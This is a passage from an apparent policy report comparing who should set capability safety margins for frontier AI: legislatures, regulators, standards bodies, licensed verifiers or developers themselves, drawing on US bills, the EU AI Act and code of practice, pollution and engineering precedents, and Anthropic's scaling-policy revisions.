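Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not formally joined the new bill by early December. It describes the bill as the least prescriptive of three serious bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The bill therefore suits a duty to disclose a margin better than a number the regulator picks.

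The revision also changes who could set a margin. The July version barred states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so a weak federal margin might have been the only one. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place. A state could require a wider margin, and a developer that wanted one policy for the whole country would have to use the widest margin any state required.

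On the day Trahan published her summary, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" and said the bill was built to adapt as the technology changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). A discussion draft followed on 2 December.

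The draft goes much further than FRONTIER. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. From inside the companies, the evaluators would see how scores changed during development, which is the evidence a regulator needs to choose a margin.

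The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could make a margin easier to calculate. If a developer could raise a model's score by no more than 2 points a month, and evaluators tested the model every three months, a margin of 6 points would cover the developer's gains between tests. The regulator would still have to estimate how much outsiders might raise the score after release.

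Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release. A licensing agency could apply a margin without publishing it, by refusing models that came too close to the threshold. That would be quick, but without the equal treatment and public reasons that a general rule provides.

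### New York and the European Commission

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's law, a department can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. New York's amended RAISE Act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could plausibly specify how developers should assess capability thresholds, including how much they allow for capability their assessments miss. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no record to judge yet.

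Its parent department proposed a cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers in September 2016, revised it after comments and had it in force by March 2017, less than six months later. A major update took about a year from formal proposal to adoption in November 2023. An established regulator can evidently come close to the brisk timetable, although this one already had staff, funding and long experience of the companies it regulated.

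The European Commission's power is wider in one respect than the Under Secretary's would be. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds for general-purpose models with systemic risk when developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can move the compute figure of 10²⁵ operations up or down and also supplement the benchmarks and indicators that identify high-impact capabilities. A capability test with a margin might enter the law as one of those indicators.

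Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states and usually publishes a draft for four weeks of feedback. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The process takes at least four months after the draft is ready. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

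The Commission does not appear to have used Article 51(3), and the figure is still 10²⁵. But in July 2025 it published guidelines that use 10²³ operations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose at all. Guidelines don't bind courts, but the Commission can issue them without waiting for Parliament and the Council. A regulator in a hurry may well prefer to set a margin the same way, which would give developers a number to follow but less certainty that courts would uphold it.

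### The margin in air pollution law

Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has required EPA to set national limits on common air pollutants at levels that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these limits. Congress thus made part of the political choice and left the size of the margin to the agency.

EPA normally makes one overall judgement about where to put the limit, without calculating the margin as a separate figure. In 2015, for example, it set the ozone limit at 70 parts per billion after giving weight to studies that found harmful effects in healthy adults who exercised while breathing ozone at 72. But the limit also depends on how EPA averages readings over hours and years, so the margin is not simply 2 parts per billion. Outsiders who want to know whether the margin has grown or shrunk have to reconstruct it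 from hundreds of pages of reasoning. A law on AI could avoid this by requiring the regulator to publish the threshold and the margin separately.

In 1977 Congress required EPA to review the limits every five years, starting in 1980. The table lists the years in which EPA completed reviews of the health-based limits, including reviews that left them unchanged.

| Pollutant | Completed decisions | Years between them |
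| --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14, 4, 11, 7, 5 |
| Particulates | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10, 9, 6, 8, 4 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1985, 1994, 2011 | 9, 17 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1985, 1996, 2010, 2018 | 11, 14, 8 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2019 | 14, 9 |
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30, 8 |

Only 3 of the 19 gaps were five years or less, and the median was nine. The worst case was lead. EPA kept its 1978 limit for thirty years, until an environmental group in Missouri sued and a court imposed a deadline. The agency then cut the limit from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre. For much of those thirty years, the legal margin for children's health was far too small or absent.

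These reviews are slow for reasons that wouldn't all apply to AI. EPA staff assess a huge scientific literature, outside advisers review their work, and the result can cost industry billions of dollars. A regulator with pooled test records could update a margin with much less effort. But the five-year duty did little by itself to make EPA act on time, and the annual review in the FRONTIER Act might also run late unless someone can enforce it.

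### The margin in water pollution law

The Clean Water Act is closer to the AI problem because its margin explicitly covers ignorance. When a river or lake is too polluted, the state (or EPA, if the state fails) calculates how much of the pollutant the water can take each day and still meet the quality standard. The Act requires this calculation to include a margin of safety for "any lack of knowledge" about how discharges affect water quality, but it doesn't specify the margin's size or a formula for setting it.

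Suppose regulators estimate that a river can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. With a 10% margin, they set aside 10 kilograms and divide the other 90 among the sources, perhaps 50 for factories and sewage plants and 40 for runoff from farms. The river will still meet the standard if its true capacity turns out to be 93 kilograms, but the margin is too small if it is 85.

EPA guidance lets states set aside an explicit share like this or build the margin into cautious assumptions elsewhere in the calculation. The second approach can be reasonable, but it hides how large the margin is. A 2020 review of these pollution limits by Nunoo and colleagues, which used software to search the documents, found that agencies setting an explicit margin commonly used conventional values such as 10%.

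A conventional margin doesn't reflect how uncertain the estimate is, though the margin exists to cover that uncertainty. A river with twenty years of measurements needs a smaller margin than one with a dozen samples, yet both may get 10%. In a 2001 report on the programme for Congress, the National Research Council recommended that EPA stop agencies from picking margins arbitrarily and require them to base the margin on an analysis of uncertainty. Nunoo and colleagues' review suggests that agencies still did not normally do this nearly two decades later.

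The agencies had the discretion that supporters of delegation want, and often some technical staff, but many still used a round number. A proper uncertainty analysis takes time and data, while 10% is easy to defend because everyone else uses it. An AI regulator could easily do the same and set a 10-point margin for every test and every developer. If the legislature wants the margin to be based on evidence, it should require the regulator to publish a calculation, such as the share of recorded gains that the margin would have covered.

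### Delay, reversal, capture and staffing

The air pollution record is the best evidence for the objection that a regulator will be too slow. One answer is for the regulator to write a formula into the rule, such as the largest recent gain on comparable models, instead of a fixed number. It could then publish a new figure every quarter without asking for comments again, since it would only be doing arithmetic. This works as long as people agree on which models are comparable and whose tests count. If the regulator has to decide those questions each quarter, developers will argue that it is making a new rule.

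A new government could undo a regulator's work more easily than it could undo a statute. In 2020 EPA kept its annual limit for fine particulates at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. It cut the limit to 9 in 2024, under a new administration, and in November 2025, after another change of administration, it asked a court to strike down the lower limit. AI policy has been at least as changeable. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the White House told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" less than three months before Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier draft in June 2026.

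Supporters of delegation reply that an agency must give reasons to repeal a rule, just as it must to issue one. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the repeal lacked that reasoning. But an administration can instead stop enforcing a margin, which is harder to challenge. The July FRONTIER Act would also have let the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. And Congress can use a quick procedure to strike down a new rule, which bars the agency from issuing one that is substantially the same without a new law.

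A regulator risks capture, meaning it comes to serve the companies it oversees, long before it makes any rule public. In a 2011 article, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Before each rule was proposed, industry had more than 80 informal contacts with the agency on average, while public interest groups averaged less than one. Public comments can only partly correct a draft that companies have already shaped. Requiring the regulator to keep a public log of these contacts would help, as would evidence from people outside the companies.

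Employees are one source of that evidence, since they know whether a company tested its model half-heartedly. The July bill would let the public report incidents to the Under Secretary, but it dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Without them, an engineer who reported a poor test could lose their job.

Staffing is the most serious problem, because most of the case for a regulator depends on expertise. Congress appropriates $15 million a year for CAISI. The June draft would have authorised $100 million and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to a question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Also in June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill to write CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by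 House Science* (2026). But the July FRONTIER Act gave the work to a new office with no authorised budget and no special hiring powers.

Such an office could still demand test results from developers, but it would struggle to repeat the tests or notice what the tests had missed. It would probably accept the developers' own estimates or choose a round number, as the water agencies did. The bill would have required the largest developers to hire private verifiers, who would have done much of the technical work.

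## The case for standards bodies, codes of practice and licensed verifiers

Most of the people who know how to bring out a model's full ability work for developers, testing organisations and universities, not for regulators. Some proposals would therefore have these specialists set the margin, whether in a technical standard, in a code of practice or through the methods of government-licensed private verifiers.

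### Margins written by engineers

Engineers have set safety margins this way for more than a century. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a code for boilers and pressure vessels, and most US states and Canadian provinces require manufacturers to follow it. Under the code, the highest stress a designer may plan for is the strength of the metal divided by a safety factor. The first edition, finished in 1914, used a factor of 5. The committee later cut this to 4, and in 1999 to 3.5 for the most common class of vessel, as steel, welding and inspection improved. For steel that breaks at 70,000 pounds per square inch, the 1999 change raised the permitted stress from 17,500 to 20,000.

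People who had designed, built and inspected pressure vessels worked out whether a margin of 3.5 was enough, so no legislature had to. They now publish a new edition of their code every two years. An AI committee could include testers from several developers, who would otherwise see only their own company's elicitation gains. It could maintain a common test and publish a new margin every year.

One standard can also serve several countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that training the largest models costs so much that developers are unlikely to build different ones for different jurisdictions (CSET, 2025). If each country set its own margin, the same model would face several triggers, and its developer would probably design for the strictest. With an international standard, developers could test once, and a country with no AI testers of its own could adopt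 the standard's margin.

The boiler code is an easier case than AI, though. Its safety factor only ever went down, over decades. An AI model, unlike a steel tank, can become more dangerous when somebody finds a better way to prompt it, so an AI committee would have to be as willing to widen its margin as to narrow it, and act much faster.

### How a private text gains legal force

US agencies usually give a standard legal force through incorporation by reference. The agency cites the standard in a rule, and the standard then binds companies as if the agency had written it. Since 1996, federal law has required agencies to use existing consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. But the citation covers only one edition. If a rule cites a 2027 edition with a margin of 10 points, and the committee widens the margin to 14 in 2028, the legal margin stays at 10 until the agency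 amends its rule. A law could adopt every future edition automatically, but that raises doubts about whether a legislature may give a private body that much power.

The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that fill in the details of EU laws. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, so a developer could use a margin of 5 when the standard called for 10, but it would have to prove that 5 was enough to meet the law.

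A code of practice has less legal weight. CSET describes the EU's code for general-purpose AI as offering a presumption of conformity, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) states only that developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. Developers still have a strong reason to sign, because those that don't have to show compliance some other way, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

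The Commission could go further by using its power under Article 56 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. Approval would give the code "general validity" across the EU. The Act doesn't specify whether this would bind developers that never signed the code, and the Commission does not appear to have used the power.

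### The EU code as an institution

Drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the work. Over 1,400 people took part, and the experts reviewed more than 1,600 written submissions and the feedback from 40 workshops (European Commission figures). They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final code on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025).

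Drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took a little over nine months and ended ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May. That is quick for a text that covers transparency, copyright and safety, and far quicker than the 32 months of an ordinary US rulemaking. The drafters saved some effort by leaving out numbers. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators and stated that they should not be expected in the final version. The Commission accepted the code without them, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* notes. The code also requires a capability margin without specifying its size, so nobody yet knows how long 1,400 participants would need to agree on a size.

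In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs asked the Commission for a way to update it. They proposed regular reviews, such as every two years, that would take less work than the original drafting. They also asked for emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". They wanted many more technical staff at the AI Office, and a unit to follow new developments, because "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier".

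The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years and may propose a faster procedure. But it invites signatories to sign each updated text, and they can withdraw at any time. Unless the AI Office changed this arrangement, an emergency update that widened the margin would bind only the developers that agreed to it, and those with the most to lose could keep to the old text or withdraw.

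No revised edition of the code appears to have come out by early December 2026. The AI Office has instead worked on how developers apply the existing one. It chairs a taskforce of the code's signatories, who numbered 29 when the taskforce began, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. The taskforce discussed the safety chapter at its fourth meeting, in July 2026 (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026). In October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report includes a detailed checklist but does not change the code.

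Guidance of this kind may be the quickest way for the EU to get a common margin. Developers who sign the code agree to read its safety chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. The office could publish a note on what it considers an adequate margin and revise it as the evidence changed, without reopening the code. It now has better means of collecting that evidence. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers. The drawback is that officials would then choose the number, with the specialists as advisers.

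### Late standards and frozen ones

Europe's formal AI standards have taken much longer than the code. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The two bodies missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

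The duties that depended on these standards were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, largely because companies would have had to comply without the standards. The Council gave final approval to the amendment in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

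These standards don't deal with dangerous capabilities, but a capability margin could have the same problem. A legislature might create a duty, leave the number to a committee, and then suspend the duty because the committee was late. A default margin in the statute that applied until the standard was ready would prevent this.

US workplace safety regulators adopted standards quickly and have kept many of them for half a century. In the early 1970s Congress let the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopt existing consensus standards without the usual rulemaking, and it did so in bulk. Its limits on exposure to about 400 chemicals come from a list that an association of industrial hygienists published in 1968. The association still updates its list every year, but most of OSHA's limits have not changed. In 1989 OSHA tried to tighten 212 limits and add 164 new ones in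 a single rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately. OSHA describes many of its limits as outdated and inadequate.

Equipment rules have also become outdated. When OSHA proposed recognising newer forklift designs in 2022, its rule still cited a standard from 1969. The agency doesn't penalise employers that follow a newer edition if it protects workers at least as well, but it doesn't require anyone to follow one. Under the same policy, a developer could adopt the committee's new margin of 14 while its competitors kept the legal margin of 10.

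For the chemicals, the specialists revised their numbers every year, but the law did not change to match. Regular editions are therefore a weak argument for a standards body unless each one can quickly become law.

### Verifiers that bring their own methods

Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, from members of the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary would license independent verification organisations. Instead of the Act citing any single text, each applicant would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

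The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Methods could improve without changes to any statute or rule. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". The head of Fathom, an organisation that spent two years developing the idea, expects a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

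Only "very large" developers would have to hire a verifier, meaning those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety framework and safeguards were adequate.

Verifiers could hardly avoid setting a margin, even though the bill doesn't ask them to. The model in the worked example scored 52 against a threshold of 60. A verifier would have to decide whether it already needed safeguards, which would depend on how much its score might rise later. Suppose the five developers' largest gains were again 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 points, and this developer's was 4.

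| Verifier's method | Margin | Score plus margin | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the client's own largest gain | 4 | 56 | No safeguards needed yet |
| Use the median of the five gains | 9 | 61 | Safeguards needed |
| Use the largest of the five gains | 14 | 66 | Safeguards needed |

All three methods would look reasonable in an application. Choosing between them is partly a political decision, because the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private company would make that judgement, subject to whatever minimum requirements the Under Secretary wrote for assessments.

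Once verifiers were at work, a margin could change quickly. If a verifier concluded from new evidence that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the verifier another seven to assess the response. By comparison, the fast timetable for a federal rule was 27 weeks. Under the bill, a developer would be fined for not hiring a verifier or not answering its report, but not for rejecting its advice. The Under Secretary would have to specify in rules when corrective action was compulsory.

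Getting started would be slow. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the office then licensed its first verifier at the end of the year, existing very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire one.

### Competition for clients

Developers would choose and pay their verifiers. In the example above, the developer saves money by hiring the verifier with a margin of 4. A verifier that insists on 14 may lose the client, which could be a large share of its market when only a handful of companies have to buy the service.

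Other industries give good reason to expect this. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations. Stations with more local competitors passed a higher share of vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed.

Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were really above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. For about half the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it didn't, and the factories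 polluted less.

The FRONTIER Act has some of these protections. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings, and GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But developers would still choose their verifiers. The bill bars developers from tying the pay of their compliance auditors, a separate group, to audit results, but for verifiers it leaves such matters to conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would write. It also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless a victim can show wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". So being "accountable for real-world outcomes", as Fathom puts it, would in practice mean risking the loss of a licence.

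A regulator could fix most of this by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a fee on developers, as in Gujarat, or by refusing to license any verifier whose margin was below a common minimum. Both options require a law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a pledge in September 2026 that focuses on independent audits. Auditors working under a pledge would face the same pressure from clients, but would have no licence to lose if they gave in to it.

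### A common minimum for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, Anterola and colleagues try to work out a common minimum for capability thresholds. They want companies to share this minimum and a way to measure it, with each free to be stricter. Without this minimum, they argue, a company with weak or unverifiable thresholds puts pressure on the others to match it.

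One method for misuse estimates the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. The difference between the estimates with and without AI is the harm that AI adds. The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model, since published weights give attackers more freedom than a service that checks its users.

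For cyberattacks, researchers have data on all three quantities. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They stress that many of the inputs are their own guesses, and they don't base the floor on this figure.

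The floor instead uses a test in which a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

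No model had completed the attack before 2026, so Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards once a model's success rate is distinguishable from zero. Their rule would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike. Under the companies' own frameworks, GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's cyber threshold, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview.

The details of the test matter as much as the floor. Models do better with more computing time, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off at the proposed budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). A model that fails every attempt at that budget might succeed with a larger one.

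Whoever picks the number of attempts also chooses part of the margin. To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, the proposal requires a statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero. But with its method, the bound is above zero after any success. One success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of one in 20 would have a 40% chance of triggering the floor in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

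The floor has no separate capability margin, since it begins when a model can already carry out the whole attack. A committee could add one by starting duties when a model averages, say, 15 steps. That threshold would have covered Claude Opus 4.6 two months before any model in the table completed the attack. Average steps are a rough guide, though, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had the same average but very different success rates.

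### No equivalent for biological weapons

The same method gave no usable floor for biological weapons, even though the companies' written thresholds are more alike there. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for researchers to estimate from past cases how often people try or succeed. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, from planning to delivery, but nobody can check their estimates against real attacks.

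Available tests are also worst at measuring help with the stages of an attack where it would matter most. Models already do very well on tests of planning and background knowledge, but obtaining materials and doing skilled laboratory work are harder obstacles. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of completing everything else, for an overall chance of 0.5%. Perfect help with planning would raise the overall chance only to 1%, while help that raised the chance of completing everything else to 10% would raise it to 5%.

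Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model, come closest to covering the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, other groups can't repeat them, and the differences may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the evidence a floor would need but do not propose one.

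A standards body could publish a cyber margin now and revise it as tests improved, but any biological margin would rest mostly on expert judgement. The case for specialists is weaker for biological margins, because their advantage over a legislature or regulator comes from better measurements.

### Industry influence and access to the text

Critics object that companies dominate standards committees. Companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, and most campaign groups can't. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies.

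The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, whose list of chemical exposure limits OSHA adopted, shows how companies can influence the limits a standards body sets. In a 1988 article, Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the organization's limits for 104 substances. For 15 of them, the official documentation relied solely on those communications.

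Defenders reply that rules can govern who sits on a committee. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, generally expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. The EU code went further by having independent experts write it, with companies commenting on drafts like everyone else. Balance is harder to achieve in AI because developers hold most of the data on elicitation gains and employ many of the people who understand it. Even a balanced committee could depend on figures that only a few members had seen. Requiring developers to give their records to every member, under confidentiality rules, would help more than adding seats.

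Another objection is that standards bodies often charge for their texts, so people may have to pay to read the law. Standards bodies answer that sales fund the work, and many now offer free, read-only access online to standards that have become law. Courts have also moved towards free access. In 2023 a US appeals court held that a nonprofit could post such standards, and in 2024 the EU's highest court ordered the Commission to release four harmonised standards on toy safety.

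The EU code is free to read, but it is harder to see how developers apply it. CSET criticises the safety chapter for requiring developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only in limited circumstances. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish their verifiers' reports with redactions for trade secrets and security. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train a model on published test questions, and some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. But a standards body or verifier can withhold the questions and still publish the margin, the computing budget and the number of attempts.

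## The case for letting developers set their own margin and disclose it

Regulators, standards committees and licensed verifiers would all depend on developers for much of the evidence behind a margin. It would be simpler to let each developer choose its own margin if it discloses the choice and its reasons. Margins work roughly this way today under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

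### What developers know

Suppose a model scores 52 against a threshold of 60, and its developer plans to release a search tool in two months that added 7 points in an internal trial. The developer's staff know that the model will soon score 59. A regulator that had only seen gains of up to 4 points on earlier models might reasonably choose a margin of 5, which would leave this model without safeguards when the tool's release brought it within one point of the threshold.

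Staff also know how good their tests are, because they have read the transcripts of failed attempts and can tell whether the model lacked a skill or its software crashed. They know how they will release the model, which affects how much outsiders can add to its capabilities. A developer might want a margin of 6 for a model that runs on its own servers and 14 for one whose weights it will publish, while a general rule would probably use one number for both.

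A developer can change its margin with every release, without a vote or a comment period, and it can act on a suspicion. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use for weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. A regulator that imposed the same safeguards on the same evidence might have had to defend them in court.

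Disclosure gives outsiders a chance to catch a poor choice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also shared an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring its own research speed. Neither was public, so this was a test of disclosure to a chosen reviewer who could see more than ordinary readers.

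### The margin in the EU code

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's safety chapter, developers are to divide each serious risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, depend on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer then applies a safety margin when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. It is broader than a capability margin, which covers only the first two.

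The code's only rule about size is that the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". The AI Office could argue that a margin of 5 was not suitable, and a developer could argue that a margin of 14 was not necessary, but the code sets no number that would settle the dispute. It does list the accuracy of past assessments among the things a margin should reflect, so a developer whose last three models gained 4, 9 and 12 points after testing would struggle to justify a margin of 5.

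Under Measure 7.2, the developer must explain in a report to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold, such as a gain of more than 8 points. Other parts of the report help the AI Office check the margin by covering the results of all relevant tests, how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, and the techniques the developer plans to use on the model over the next six months, such as the search tool in the example above.

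The developer must keep the report up to date. If it adds a tool that materially changes the model's abilities, it must finish a new risk assessment before users get the tool. If outsiders find a better way to use the model, the developer must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also normally give the AI Office a new version at least every six months.

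The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. A developer acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but must send an interim version, including the margin, without delay.

The public sees at most a summary, from which developers may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the test results and safeguards at a high level but need not mention the margin, so a developer could comply with the code without publishing its margin's unit, number or method. If five developers chose margins of 3, 5, 8, 10 and 14, only the AI Office could notice the spread.

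For now, disclosure in the EU goes to a regulator, which is useful only if the regulator has the staff to read the reports and is willing to object. Researchers, rival companies and journalists can't do this in the regulator's place.

### How companies have changed their margins

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic predicted that trying to define every future safety level at once would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". The policy's margin, a 6x buffer in effective compute, lasted about thirteen months.

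Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. It explains in the change log of its current policy that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require". Instead of applying a fixed number, staff had to match the effort they expected from potential attackers, estimate informally how further research would improve the model, and make a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold. Under this test, as worded in a May 2025 version of the policy, a model could go ahead with the existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

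The explanation is candid and probably correct, since nobody had shown that 6 was the right multiple. But an outsider with access to the training records could have checked whether Anthropic was inside its 6x buffer, whereas "sufficiently far away" depends on the judgement of the person who applies it. Anthropic could instead have kept a provisional number and published each revision.

In the same update, Anthropic stopped giving a number for the margin and doubled the longest interval between full assessments from three months of improvements to six. Testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. That is a fair reason, but a longer interval needs a wider margin. At the worked example's pace of 9 points in three months, a developer that tests every six months needs a margin of 18 points to cover the gains between tests.

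In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3 of the policy, which changed what happens when a model reaches a capability threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The old version specified the safeguards required at each capability level and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. Under the new one, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, in which it argues that its decisions are justified. It separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not.

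Competition was part of the reason Anthropic changed its policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside the company, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. That is accurate, but this freedom to revise is also the main weakness of a self-set margin, because a developer under pressure can narrow the margin, or keep it and weaken what it triggers.

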